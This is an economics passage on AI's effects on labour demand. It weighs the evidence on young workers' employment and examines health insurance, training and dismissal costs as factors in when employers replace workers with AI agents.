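The most serious challenge to the payroll study concerns timing. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), by two economists at Google, examines 238 million American job postings. Postings for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, and many exposed jobs are in technology, finance and professional services, which Iscenko and Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs. They also doubt that companies could have reorganized around AI so quickly. Almost half of the early decline in employment among young software and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for large companies.

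They add that a hiring freeze can look like discrimination against the young when it isn't. If an occupation has equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65, and hires and dismisses nobody for a year, its 22–25 age group shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every older group stays the same size, because people move up from the group below. So the lack of a gap among experienced workers is weaker evidence against a general slowdown than it appears.

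Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation using an existing measure of how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. They found that exposed occupations are, if anything, less sensitive than others. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the estimated decline for the most exposed young workers almost unchanged, at 17.8 percentage points instead of 17.9. The measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. The gap kept widening after interest rates had stabilized and begun to fall, which is stronger evidence against the explanation. A similar gap appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where fewer people start work at 22.

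Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) conceded part of the point about timing in a February note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. Once they controlled for changes affecting each firm as a whole, the decline became significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. The August revision adds that these firm-level estimates are sensitive to how the researchers process the data.

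Trends before ChatGPT also complicate the comparison. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when many office workers could work from home. Young workers' employment in the most exposed group rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. Reversing the pandemic gain accounts for the first 13 points of that fall, but a return to normal would not explain the remaining 17, which took relative employment below its level in 2018 and 2019.

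Adjusting for education reduces the estimate more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the estimated decline halved, from 18 to 9 percentage points, and was only marginally significant. In a second sample it fell from 19 to 6 points and was not significant. They argue that the adjustment may remove part of the effect they are looking for, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. But it would also remove the effect of anything else that hurt graduates after the pandemic. The data can't be used to separate these explanations, so the range of 9 to 18 points is a fairer summary than either number alone.

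The national figures are smaller still. Between 2022 and 2024, the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, shows a gap of about 2 percentage points between the most and least exposed young workers, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The gaps in the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration.

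Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, raise a different problem, which is that young workers in exposed industries also fared worse around ordinary recessions. They used government employment records to compare young and older workers in exposed and other industries. The relative decline for young workers in exposed industries was about 16 percent in the recent period, 15 percent around the 2001 recession and 18 percent around the 2008–09 recession. In the earlier episodes, however, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, while recently their employment appears to have held up.

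Oi's theory predicts that resemblance. Employers that have already spent money hiring and training their staff will cut hiring first, whether demand falls because of AI, interest rates or a recession. The payroll data are therefore reasonable evidence of how employers reduce their workforce, but much weaker evidence of why they reduce it.

Raymond and Dillon's comparison is more useful for identifying the cause, because the companies it compares faced the same interest rates in the same month. They estimate that Copilot accounted for between 10 and 51 percent of the fall in technical hiring from 2022 to 2024, depending on how far their result applies to other adopters.

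### Training costs or codified knowledge

Iscenko and Curto Millet also found that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, and that junior postings stabilized sooner. This is consistent with the prediction that vacancies disappear before occupied jobs, since that prediction applies to vacancies at every level of seniority, but it is evidence against the idea that employers singled out beginners.

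In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) scored the tasks in 9.4 million American job postings by how much AI could speed them up. Senior postings shifted away from such tasks earlier than junior ones, mostly because companies advertised a different mix of senior jobs. For junior jobs, companies also rewrote what each job involved, a change that a count of vacancies would miss.

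If beginners do lose the most, one leading explanation is that their jobs require expensive training that the employer has not yet paid for. The other is that AI substitutes best for codified knowledge, which can be written down and taught from textbooks. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge, which comes from practice.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored every occupation on its reliance on codified knowledge and on tacit knowledge. Entry-level employment grew more slowly where work relied more on codified knowledge, but this relationship was no longer significant once they adjusted for education. Experienced workers' employment grew faster where work relied more on tacit knowledge, and this relationship remained significant after the adjustment. However, the tacit index partly measures how much on-the-job training an occupation requires. A company that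 has paid for long training has a reason to keep its experienced staff even if AI could do their work, so the result is consistent with either training costs or AI's inability to do the work.

The Copilot study is a better test. Raymond and Dillon estimated how much of each technical job consists of coding, from 47 percent for software engineers to 5 percent for design engineers. Among companies that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent. Junior hiring in the four roles with the least coding did not fall, even though those recruits need training too. So training costs are not enough to eliminate a vacancy unless the tool can also do the work.

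Separating the explanations requires holding the work constant and changing only the cost of training. Comparing insiders with outsiders in the same role comes close. As mentioned earlier, outside hiring of experienced software engineers fell but internal hiring did not, which suggests that training and other hiring costs matter. For junior engineers, outside hires fell by about 9 percent after a review, and internal appointments, including former interns, fell by about 10 percent. This suggests that companies wanted less of the work itself, regardless of who would do it, but the internal figure is too imprecise to settle the matter.

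Better evidence would come from employers whose recruits do the same work but take different lengths of time to train, say eight weeks in one office and thirty in another. If training costs explain the age pattern, the office with longer training should stop hiring first. If codified knowledge explains it, both should stop at about the same time.

A forecast would depend on which explanation is right, because cheaper training, perhaps with AI tutors, would save some junior jobs under the first but very few under the second.

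### Losing the posts where people learn

Companies also use junior jobs to produce experienced workers. Ide models how automating routine tasks affects this process. In the model, each person is a novice for one period and an expert for the next. Each novice works for one expert and acquires exactly that expert's skill. To produce anything, an expert needs several novices to do the routine work that machines cannot. There are equal numbers of novices and experts, so only the most skilled experts get novices.

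If each expert needs four novices, only the top quarter of experts teach. If automation cuts the requirement to two, the top quarter can employ only half of the novices, and the rest go to experts in the next quarter down. Every novice still has a job, and output rises at first because the machines are more productive and more experts are working. But growth then slows because half of the next generation has learned from weaker teachers, a loss that a count of junior jobs would not show.

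In Ide's model, the market does not correct the problem because novices cannot pay enough for the best training. They would borrow against their future earnings to work for a top expert, but lenders cannot take their skills as collateral. The expert gains nothing from what a former trainee earns years later, and so gives up the training post too readily.

Automation may instead lead the best experts to teach more novices than before, if it saves experts enough supervision time to take on more projects. New kinds of work that need people would have the same effect. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits displacement better, but direct evidence on who now learns from whom is scarce, and so far consists mainly of anecdotes about graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. The model is also deliberately simple and omits that real trainees learn from several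 people and from their own mistakes.

Beyond the next few years, the main consequence of training fewer juniors is that experienced workers may become scarcer. An employer can save money now by not training juniors and hire experienced people from elsewhere later, but this stops working if most employers do it. Wages for experienced staff would then rise, and probably hiring costs too. Linckh, Muehlemann and Pfeifer, in *Beggars cannot be choosers*, found that when workers are harder to find, firms accept less able recruits and spend more on bringing them up to standard. A one-standard-deviation tightening of the labor market went with a 10 percent longer adaptation period and 12 percent more hours of informal training. Higher wages and hiring costs would raise the break-even cost for senior vacancies, so cutting junior hiring today could make it easier for agents to take senior posts later.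 The higher costs could also lead some companies to start training juniors again.

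## Estimating health insurance and other costs paid per worker

Per-worker costs raise the break-even cost equally for filled and vacant jobs. In the United States, health insurance is by far the largest such cost. These costs are easier to estimate than training costs because insurers bill employers for them and several surveys collect the amounts. Deciding which costs to count is harder than measuring them.

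### Which benefits are per-worker costs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), estimated that American private employers spent $46.60 per hour worked in March 2026, of which $14.01 went to benefits. Most benefits rise with pay, so only part of the $14.01 is a fixed cost of having someone on the payroll.

| Cost to private employers | Per hour worked | How it behaves |
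|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | $32.60 | Rises with pay |
| Paid leave, overtime and bonuses | $5.44 | Rises with pay |
| Social Security and Medicare taxes | $2.78 | Rises with pay, up to a ceiling for Social Security |
| Retirement plans | $1.57 | Mostly rises with pay |
| Workers' compensation | $0.42 | Mostly rises with pay |
| Life and disability insurance | $0.20 | Mostly rises with pay |
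| Health insurance | $3.41 | Fixed per person |
| Unemployment insurance taxes | $0.18 | Mostly fixed per person |

The Bureau lists these costs but does not classify them as fixed or variable, and the classification here is approximate. Unemployment tax counts as mostly fixed because it applies only up to a low ceiling, which is $7,000 of yearly pay for the federal tax.

The two fixed items come to $3.59 an hour, about a quarter of benefit costs and 7.7 percent of total compensation. A forecaster who entered all benefits as *H* would overstate *H* almost fourfold. The break-even cost for a whole job would stay the same, since it depends on the sum of *W* and *H*, but cutting a worker's hours would look less worthwhile than it is.

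A yearly salary already includes vacation pay, so adding the Bureau's paid-leave line to a salary would count that money twice. The Bureau lists paid leave separately because it divides every cost by hours actually worked. For the same reason, a full-time year in these statistics is about 1,900 hours, not 2,080.

By June the total had reached $46.89 an hour, and benefits still made up 30 percent of it, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026). The Bureau will drop workers' compensation from the series starting with the December 2026 figures, which will lower the reported total by about 40 cents an hour without reducing what employers pay.

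### The premium for one worker

The Bureau's averages include workers without coverage. The usual source for the cost of insuring a covered worker is the *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* from KFF, a health policy nonprofit that runs the survey every year. *Job-Based Health Plan Costs Rise, With Little Relief in Sight* (Appleby, 2026) reports that the average family premium is $28,303, of which the worker pays $7,471, leaving $20,832 for the employer.

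Single coverage costs much less than family coverage, with an average premium of $9,804 (Levin-Scherz, *Employer-sponsored health insurance family premiums now average over $28,000*, 2026). In 2025, the average premium was $9,325 (KFF, *Employer Health Benefits 2025 Annual Survey*, 2025), and workers paid $1,440 of it, or about 15% (TechTarget, *Family premiums for employer coverage jump 6% in 2025*, 2025). If workers pay the same share in 2026, the employer pays about $8,300.

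When an employer contributes the same amount for every worker, that amount is a larger share of a low salary than of a high one. In 2021 the average employer contribution to a family plan was $16,253, or 46 percent of a $35,000 salary and 14 percent of a $120,000 one. With the 2026 contribution, the shares of the same salaries are 60 and 17 percent. Most of that increase is misleading, though, because many people who earned $35,000 in 2021 now earn more. Consumer prices rose 22.8 percent over those five years, and if both salaries had kept pace, the shares would be 48 and 14 percent.

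Not everyone takes family coverage, and some people take none, so the average per-worker cost of a job is

$$H = e\,[\,f P_f + (1-f) P_s\,] + O$$

Here *e* is the fraction of workers who enroll, *f* is the fraction of enrollees who choose family coverage, and *P_f* and *P_s* are the employer's contributions to family and single plans. *O* is everything else the employer pays per worker, such as unemployment tax, a laptop and software licenses. If everyone enrolls and 30 percent choose family coverage, the employer's contributions average about $12,050 per worker, close to the $12,000 in the earlier example. If only 60 percent enroll, they average about $7,200.

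The employer has to use an average like this for a vacancy because it doesn't know who will take the job. It does know what each current employee costs, which could be nothing for one on a spouse's plan and more than $20,000 for another. Costs also vary between employers. Levin-Scherz notes that 38 percent of covered workers are at companies where family premiums exceed $30,000.

### Which jobs carry the heaviest per-worker costs

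Among workers with the same health plan, its cost relative to pay is highest for the lowest-paid. But many of the lowest-paid jobs come without insurance. In the Bureau's figures, which count the cost for workers without coverage as zero, health insurance costs an average of $0.70 an hour at the 10th percentile of wages, $3.36 at the median and $6.31 at the 90th percentile. These amounts are about 5, 14 and 10 percent of wages, so the cost relative to pay is highest somewhere in the middle of the wage distribution.

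| Private-sector jobs | Insurance cost per hour worked | As a share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Service jobs in leisure and hospitality | $0.70 | 4% |
| Retail sales | $1.18 | 6% |
| Professional | $5.31 | 11% |
| Management, business and finance | $6.52 | 11% |
| Factory production | $3.61 | 15% |
| Office and administrative support, all industries | $3.98 | 16% |
| Office and administrative support, health care | $4.55 | 20% |
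| Office and administrative support, financial activities | $5.40 | 20% |

These amounts include life and disability insurance, which are small. Among the broad occupational groups, office and administrative support has the highest ratio of insurance costs to wages, and much of its work is paperwork, scheduling and record-keeping that a software agent can attempt. Factory production has a similar ratio, but an agent without a body cannot do most of that work. In state and local government, insurance for office staff costs 28 percent of wages, though the Bureau cautions against comparing government directly with private industry because the two employ people for different kinds of work.

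Judging by per-worker costs, clerical jobs at employers with generous benefits are early candidates for displacement, ahead of many lower-paid jobs. A bank that cuts a clerk's job paying $27 an hour saves roughly $10,000 a year in insurance on top of the wage, while a restaurant that cuts a cashier's job may save almost nothing beyond the wage.

### What happened when premiums rose

If per-worker costs affect who keeps a job, employment should fall when premiums rise for reasons unrelated to the employer's business. This effect is hard to observe because employers partly choose their premiums. A growing company that wants to attract staff may buy a better plan, which would make expensive insurance appear to raise employment.

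Gao, Ge and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *How Do Health Insurance Costs Affect Firm Labor Composition and Technology Investment?* by using insurers' losses. An insurer that has paid out a lot in claims tends to raise prices for all its customers, including employers whose own staff stayed healthy. Federal rules strengthen this link by requiring insurers to spend at least 85 percent of large employers' premiums on claims over three years or send rebates. After recent losses, insurers can therefore charge more without owing rebates.

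Gao and colleagues combined Census and tax records on American workers from 2012 to 2019 with companies' benefit filings. The sample excluded unionized and self-insured firms, and the average firm had 270 employees. A one-standard-deviation increase in an insurer's losses raised its customers' premiums by about 1.5 to 2 percent. They then estimated how employment changed with the part of each premium predicted by insurers' losses, comparing each firm with itself in other years and controlling for nationwide changes.

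A 10 percent rise in premiums reduced employment by 2 to 3 percent. In the strictest of the main comparisons, between firms in the same state and industry in the same year, the estimate drops to 1.7 percent and is only marginally significant. Insurers' losses did not predict higher claims by the employer's own staff, so it is unlikely that the firms that shrank simply had sicker workers.

The decline came mainly from existing staff. For a 10 percent rise in premiums, firms retained about 2.8 percent fewer people, while the estimated fall in new hires was 1.4 percent and not statistically significant. Raymond and Dillon found the opposite pattern with GitHub Copilot, where hiring fell and departures did not change. This contrast fits the prediction that training costs protect existing staff but per-worker costs do not. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the hiring estimate is imprecise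 enough to allow a fall of more than 5 percent. Gao and colleagues also could not distinguish dismissals from resignations, and some people may have left because their employer made them pay more for coverage.

Lower-paid workers were more likely to leave when premiums rose. A 10 percent rise increased a worker's chance of leaving by about 1 percentage point more than it did for a colleague whose past earnings were one standard deviation higher. The chance of being out of work rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points more, so the lower-paid workers were not just moving to better jobs. The employment effect was also larger at firms where premiums were high relative to payroll (3.4 percent against 0.7 percent), as one would expect of a flat cost, but the difference is not statistically significant.

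Firms also spent 1 to 2 percent more on IT per person for each 1 percent rise in premiums. Up to 0.3 percentage points of that increase came from dividing the same budget among fewer people, but Gao and colleagues report that total IT budgets rose as well.

None of this involved AI agents, which hardly existed before 2020. An IT budget covers computers, software and maintenance, and the data don't show whether the new equipment did the departed workers' tasks. Manual workers were especially likely to leave, and a software agent could not have replaced most of them. The study is evidence that raising the cost per worker leads firms to employ fewer people and spend more on technology, but it doesn't measure which jobs an agent can do.

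The 2 to 3 percent figure is also an unreliable measure of how strongly employers react to labor costs. Health insurance is less than a tenth of the cost of an average worker, so a 10 percent rise in premiums adds under 1 percent to that cost. A 2 to 3 percent fall in employment is a surprisingly large response to such a small increase. Gao and colleagues advise against reading it as employers' response alone. Enrollment in the health plans fell by almost 8 percent, so workers were reacting too. Insurers' losses also moved premiums by only about 2 percent at a time, so the effect of a 10 percent rise is an extrapolation.

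Equitable Growth's *Hospital consolidation and rising health care prices lead to job losses* describes further evidence in the same direction, from a study that used hospital mergers as the source of higher prices. A more direct test for agents would be to repeat the insurer-loss comparison on data from 2025 onward, with spending on agents in place of IT budgets.

### Longer hours, part-time jobs and lower wages

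An agent has to be cheaper than the cheapest way of having people do the work, which may not be the current way. High per-worker costs give employers several reasons to rearrange the work before they replace anyone.

One option is to have fewer people work longer. The economists David Cutler and Brigitte Madrian found in 1998 that rising health insurance costs went along with longer working hours, according to the literature review by Gao and colleagues. Overtime at time and a half costs an extra half hour's pay per hour. An hour from a new colleague costs ordinary pay plus a share of that person's fixed costs. For a full-time post, overtime is the cheaper choice when

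$$H + \frac{F}{a} > \frac{W}{2}$$

In the $50,000 job from the earlier example, the left side is about $14,800 and the right side is $25,000, so hiring is cheaper than overtime. In a $35,000 job with family coverage, the insurance premium alone is $20,832, more than the $17,500 on the right side, so overtime is cheaper. For salaried staff who get no overtime pay, longer hours are cheaper still, at least until they tire or quit.

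Employers can also use longer hours to get around the whole-worker problem. Suppose an agent does 27 percent of the work of a ten-person team, which leaves 7.3 full-time jobs. The employer could keep eight people, but the eighth would cost $64,800 a year, while having seven people each work about 4 percent longer would cost $22,500 in overtime. With seven people, the team loses three of its ten posts but only 27 percent of its hours, so statistics on hours would slightly understate the loss of jobs.

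Another option is to offer part-time jobs without insurance. Federal law requires employers with at least 50 full-time employees to offer coverage to nearly everyone who works 30 hours a week or more, but not to people who work less. In June 2026, benefits cost employers $5.05 an hour for part-time workers and $17.03 for full-time workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, though part of the gap reflects part-time workers' lower pay.

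In the earlier example, an employer could fill the $64,800 vacancy with two half-time workers. They would cost about $55,600 a year, which includes $50,000 in pay and twice the yearly charge for hiring and training. This assumes that the $12,000 of per-worker costs is all insurance and that the employer doesn't insure part-timers. An agent at $60,000 would cost less than the full-time worker but more than the pair. The saving from hiring part-timers depends on how long they stay. If they leave after a year, the pair costs $71,000.

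The evidence on part-time work is mixed. Katherine Baicker and Amitabh Chandra found in 2006 that higher premiums made people less likely to work full-time. In the insurer-loss study, lower-paid workers became more likely to work part-time than their better-paid colleagues, but the overall share of part-timers at each firm did not change. Employers can also use temporary workers from an agency, paying the agency's fee instead of the premium. The comparison with an AI agent is then the same as for a contractor.

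Workers may also bear the cost. If wages fall by as much as premiums rise, the sum of *W* and *H* stays the same, and so does the break-even cost. Several older studies that Gao and colleagues cite found that wages fall to offset some of the cost of health insurance. If wages fall by $600 when premiums rise by $1,000, the break-even cost rises by only $400. Employers have less room to cut the pay of workers near the minimum wage.

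Employers can probably offset more of a premium increase by lowering wages when more of them face it. An insurer's losses raise premiums only for its own customers, and a company that cuts pay when its rivals don't will lose staff. When premiums rise everywhere, workers have fewer better offers to leave for. Estimates based on insurers' losses may therefore overstate how many jobs a national rise in premiums would eliminate.

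Appleby reports that in 2026, 44 percent of large employers passed on the cost more directly by raising what workers had to pay toward coverage. The average family premium rose by $1,310, of which workers paid $621, so the employer's contribution rose by $689, or 3.4 percent. Indeed Hiring Lab puts wage growth over the year to early 2026 at 3.4 percent too, but shows employers' overall health insurance costs rising about 5.8 percent. Per-worker costs therefore kept up with pay by the first measure but outpaced it by the second. Employers can keep *H* down for a while by charging workers more, but some of those workers will ask for higher wages or leave.

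### Flat premiums and payroll taxes

Most rich countries do not finance health care with a flat premium for each employee. In *The Health Wedge and Labor Market Inequality*, Finkelstein, McQuillan and colleagues (2023) modeled what would have happened in 2019 if the United States had replaced employers' premiums with a payroll tax proportional to earnings. Premiums averaged about $12,000 that year, while workers without a college degree earned about $50,000 and those with one about $100,000.

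If there are equal numbers of the two kinds of worker, a 16 percent payroll tax would raise the same amount as the premiums. The table shows the yearly cost of employing each kind, excluding hiring, training and exit costs and assuming pay stays the same.

| How the country finances health care | $50,000 job | $100,000 job |
|---|---|---|
| Flat premium of $12,000 per worker | $62,000 | $112,000 |
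| Payroll tax of 16 percent | $58,000 | $116,000 |
| General taxation, with nothing collected from employers | $50,000 | $100,000 |

An agent that can do the lower-paid job for $60,000 is cheaper than the worker under the flat premium but not under the payroll tax. An agent that can do the higher-paid job for $114,000 is cheaper than the worker only under the payroll tax. So a flat premium encourages employers to replace lower-paid workers first, and a payroll tax shifts some of that incentive toward replacing higher-paid workers.

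In practice, pay would change. Finkelstein and colleagues let wages adjust in their model and estimate that, under the payroll tax, workers without college degrees would have earned $1,700 (3 percent) more per year and nearly 500,000 more of them would have had jobs. The gap between college and non-college wages would have been 11 percent smaller. The higher earnings would offset part of the $4,000 difference in the table.

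How much a country spends on health care matters for wages, as does how it pays. In a second scenario, Finkelstein and colleagues kept the flat premium but cut American health spending to the same share of GDP as Canada's. Earnings of workers without degrees rose by 5 percent, more than under the payroll tax, but the wage gap shrank by only 5 percent. Both scenarios come from a simplified model fitted to 2019 data, and neither includes AI agents.

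Other things equal, agents should displace clerical and other lower-middle-paid jobs sooner, and highly paid jobs somewhat later, in the United States than in a country that funds health care through payroll contributions. In countries that use general taxation, employers save less by replacing any worker, although workers who pay high income taxes may demand higher salaries. Real systems also mix these forms. Germany, for example, charges health contributions as a percentage of pay up to a ceiling, above which the contribution effectively stops rising with pay.

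Displacement should also take a different form where a payroll tax funds health care. The tax falls with hours, so it gives employers no reason to cut one whole job rather than trim hours across several. If an agent takes over 30 percent of a job, these employers are more likely to shorten workers' weeks, while employers in the United States are more likely to keep fewer people at full hours. Simply comparing countries would not be enough to test this, because many countries with payroll-funded health care also make it expensive to dismiss people.

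## Estimating the cost of ending employment

An employer who ends a job stops paying the salary and the health insurance, but may owe severance pay, have to give months of notice or face a lawsuit. In the earlier example, these exit costs lowered the incumbent's break-even cost by about $2,260 a year. The reduction can be close to zero or several times that amount, depending mostly on the employee's type of contract.

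### Severance, notice and disputes

For one worker, the exit cost is

$$X = S + (1-v)\,n\,c + \pi D$$

*S* is severance pay, *n* is the number of weeks' notice, *c* is the weekly cost of keeping the person on, and *v* is the share of that cost the employer gets back as useful work during the notice period. The probability of a legal dispute is *π*, and *D* is the average cost of one, including lawyers' fees and any settlement.

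Severance and notice are usually the easier costs to estimate, because the law, a union agreement or the employment contract often sets a minimum. An employer can estimate the probability and cost of a dispute from its own past dismissals, though a small company will have had too few for a reliable estimate.

Most American employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. But Bena, Ortiz-Molina and Simintzi (2017) explain in *Labor Dismissal Costs and Process Innovation* that courts in 46 states recognized exceptions to this rule between 1973 and 1995, exposing employers to potentially costly lawsuits. The $8,000 exit cost in the earlier example could come from six weeks' severance ($5,770) and a 3 percent chance of a dispute costing $75,000 (an expected cost of $2,250). American employers often offer severance in return for a promise not to sue,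 so a company that stopped offering it would save $5,770 but might face more disputes.

Employees with strong statutory protection cost much more to dismiss. Suppose the law requires three months' notice and a month's pay for each year of service, and a worker in the same $50,000 job has been there for ten years. Severance comes to $41,700. Employing the worker through the notice period costs $15,500, half of which the employer gets back as useful work. A 10 percent chance of a dispute costing $40,000 adds $4,000, bringing the total to about $53,400.

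The table below compares four hypothetical arrangements. Each costs $62,000 a year while it lasts and would otherwise continue for four years.

| Arrangement | What ending it costs | Exit cost | Break-even cost for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer between tasks | Nothing | $0 | $62,000 |
| Agency worker | Two weeks' fee | $2,400 | $61,300 |
| At-will employee | Severance and the risk of a dispute | $8,000 | $59,700 |
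| Protected employee with ten years' service | Severance, notice and the risk of a dispute | $53,400 | $46,900 |

An agent costing $55,000 a year would be cheaper than anyone in the table except the protected employee. If that employee would have stayed another fifteen years instead of four, the employer could spread the exit cost over more years, and the break-even cost would rise to about $56,900. A forecast for long-serving staff therefore needs both the years they have already worked, which often determine their severance, and the years they would probably have stayed.

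The exit cost for outsourced work, as for other contract work, depends on the time left on the contract. If the client must pay out the last six months in full, ending the work costs $31,000 per post, more than dismissing an at-will employee.

The supplier may also bring in agents before the client does. A supplier that charges for each resolved customer query has a strong reason to automate because it keeps the savings until the next renewal, whereas one that bills by the hour would reduce its own revenue by automating. Either way, the supplier has to pay the exit costs of its own employees, and may have built them into its fee. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the contract sets the price as well as when it ends.

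Employers use freelancers and suppliers partly to avoid exit costs. *Robots and Labor Regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2022) cites research on the American court rulings by David Autor and coauthors, who concluded that the new exceptions reduced local employment by up to 1.7 percentage points and contributed significantly to outsourcing. Companies may therefore have already given freelancers and suppliers the work they were most likely to stop buying. Those arrangements could shrink first even if exit costs did not influence the later decision to use an agent.

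### What happened to freelance spending

The most direct evidence on freelancers is *Payrolls to Prompts*, which tracks how much companies spend on online labor marketplaces and on AI. Ryan Stevens, director of applied sciences at the expense-management company Ramp, wrote it using payment data from Ramp's customers. It covers firms that bought work through marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022.

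Between the last quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 percent to 0.14 percent. The share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that used marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

In these totals, the AI share rose more than five times as much as the marketplace share fell, so most of the AI spending must have been for something other than replacing freelancers. To estimate how much AI it takes to replace a freelancer, Stevens compared firms by how much of their spending had gone to marketplaces before ChatGPT. By the third quarter of 2025, the marketplace share had fallen about 15 percentage points more in the most exposed group than in the least exposed, and the AI share had risen 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that the most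 exposed firms spent an extra $0.03 on AI for each dollar they cut from marketplaces. The figure for the next most exposed group was $0.30, but this was statistically significant only in the final quarter.

The $0.03 figure is less precise than it looks. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, and the 20- to 25-fold saving in the paper's own summary implies $0.04 to $0.05. The paper describes the most exposed group both as a quartile of firms and as firms that devoted at least 75 percent of their spending to marketplaces, so it isn't clear how unusual those firms were. Stevens also could not observe what companies paid engineers to make the AI work, or what they spent on AI from Google, Meta and Microsoft.

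A more basic problem is that the comparison selects firms because they spent heavily on freelancers in early 2022. Some were probably in the middle of one-off projects, so their spending would have fallen anyway. Consistent with this, Stevens notes that the most exposed firms were already spending significantly more on marketplaces in late 2021 than in the baseline period.

The paper also dates ChatGPT's release to October 2022 instead of November 30, 2022, and its equation counts July 2022 onward as after the release. This could distort the estimates for 2022 but matters little for those from 2025.

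Even if AI did replace these freelancers, low exit costs may not be the reason. Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, a summary of the research, gives two explanations. One is that companies can let freelance contracts expire without severance or a formal dismissal process. The other is that freelancers usually sell well-defined tasks, such as writing a blog post or designing a logo, which require little knowledge of the company and suit language models. An employer who has written instructions for someone outside the company has already done much of the work of writing them for an agent.

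Differences among freelancers show that the task matters. Stevens cites research in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for machine-learning programming and chatbot development held steady or rose. Exit costs cannot explain that difference, because a client can drop a translator as easily as a programmer.

Exit costs might still explain why a freelance translator loses work before an employed one. Testing this would require data on companies that use both freelancers and employees for the same kind of translation, and the Ramp data contain no payroll information. The freelance figures are therefore a reasonable early sign of which tasks AI can do well enough, but they don't measure how long exit costs would delay the same change in permanent jobs.

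### Freelancers in low-wage countries

When there is no exit cost, the break-even cost is the freelancer's fee, which varies widely around the world. Suppose an American freelancer charges $1,000 for a job and a freelancer in Nairobi charges $250. If AI costs $0.30 for each dollar of American freelance work it replaces, it costs $300 for this job, and the freelancer in Nairobi is cheaper. At $0.03 per dollar, AI costs $30, which is less than either freelancer charges. Low pay therefore weakens the case for automation only while AI remains fairly expensive.

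Latif (2026) argues in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* that freelancers in developing countries have won offshored jobs by charging less, and that AI could take this advantage away. Latif's model scores four kinds of freelance work (writing, virtual assistance, transcription, and web and software development) separately on how much AI disrupts the work and how much it threatens the worker's livelihood. All four scored high on disruption but lower on threat to livelihood, partly because AI also saves time on unpaid tasks such as writing proposals.

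Latif then surveyed 52 online freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20 of them. They reported changes in how they work and growing competition, but said that learning new skills and using AI themselves affected how much they worried about losing work. The sample is small, and a survey of freelancers is likely to miss people who have already quit freelancing. Still, the findings suggest that a freelancer who uses AI can compete with a client who might otherwise use it directly. If AI lets the Nairobi freelancer finish the $250 job in half the time, the fee could fall to $125 without lowering the freelancer's hourly income.

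### Does dismissal law encourage automation?

A strict dismissal law could speed up automation, because exit costs discourage hiring, or slow it down, because they also discourage dismissal.

Both effects appear in the example of the protected worker. Suppose the employer has a one-in-four chance of having to dismiss a new hire after four years, when the exit cost would be about $28,400. Allowing for that risk raises the break-even cost of an agent for a new post from $64,800 to about $66,500. For the incumbent with ten years' service, the break-even cost is only $46,900. If an agent costs between $46,900 and $66,500, the employer would use it to fill a vacancy but not to replace the incumbent.

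Several studies conclude that protection against dismissal encourages labor-saving technology. Bena and colleagues studied the American exceptions to at-will employment, in particular the good-faith exception, which comes closest to a general ban on dismissal without just cause. State courts adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare companies in states with and without it. They counted patent claims for production methods separately from claims for new products.

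In the 2017 draft, patent claims for production methods rose by about 7 to 11 percent after a state adopted the exception, while claims for products did not change much. The effect was larger in industries with more routine work and higher labor costs. UBC Sauder's *Employee protections can lead companies to innovate — and shed jobs* (2022) reports an increase of 6.1 to 13.4 percent from the paper's later version. Adoption in a neighboring state had no effect, which makes a regional economic trend a less likely explanation. But the patents do not show that anyone lost a job to the new methods.

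Manera and Uccioli's *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption* (2024) examines the innovations companies introduced, whether or not they patented them. It compares manufacturers in 18 European countries between 2000 and 2016. Five of these countries had made it much easier to use temporary contracts. After those changes, the share of innovating companies that improved only their production methods fell by 10 percentage points, or 35 percent of its earlier level, and the share introducing new products rose by 10 points. Manera and Uccioli suggest that companies have less reason to economize on permanent staff when they can adjust their workforce with temporary workers.

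This fits the theory that exit costs encourage automation. But the reforms gave employers a way to avoid those costs, much as freelance marketplaces do, and did not change how hard it was to dismiss permanent employees.

The evidence on industrial robots is divided. Presidente (2017), in *Labor Services At Will*, compared robot investment in 18 sectors before and after reforms to dismissal law in 14 countries. Stricter protection led to more investment in robots, particularly in sectors with unpredictable business conditions. Presidente's explanation is that an employer can switch off a robot when demand falls, but has to keep paying an employee it cannot easily dismiss. An AI agent billed by the task would be more flexible still, since the employer would not have to buy a machine.

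Traverso and colleagues found the opposite overall. Across 19 countries from 2006 to 2016, stricter dismissal law was associated with fewer robots. The relationship was less negative in sectors that use a lot of machinery and buildings, where an employer loses more if workers use their bargaining position to demand higher pay. The results held only for substantive limits on dismissal, not for procedural requirements, which is a reason not to treat every rule as equally costly.

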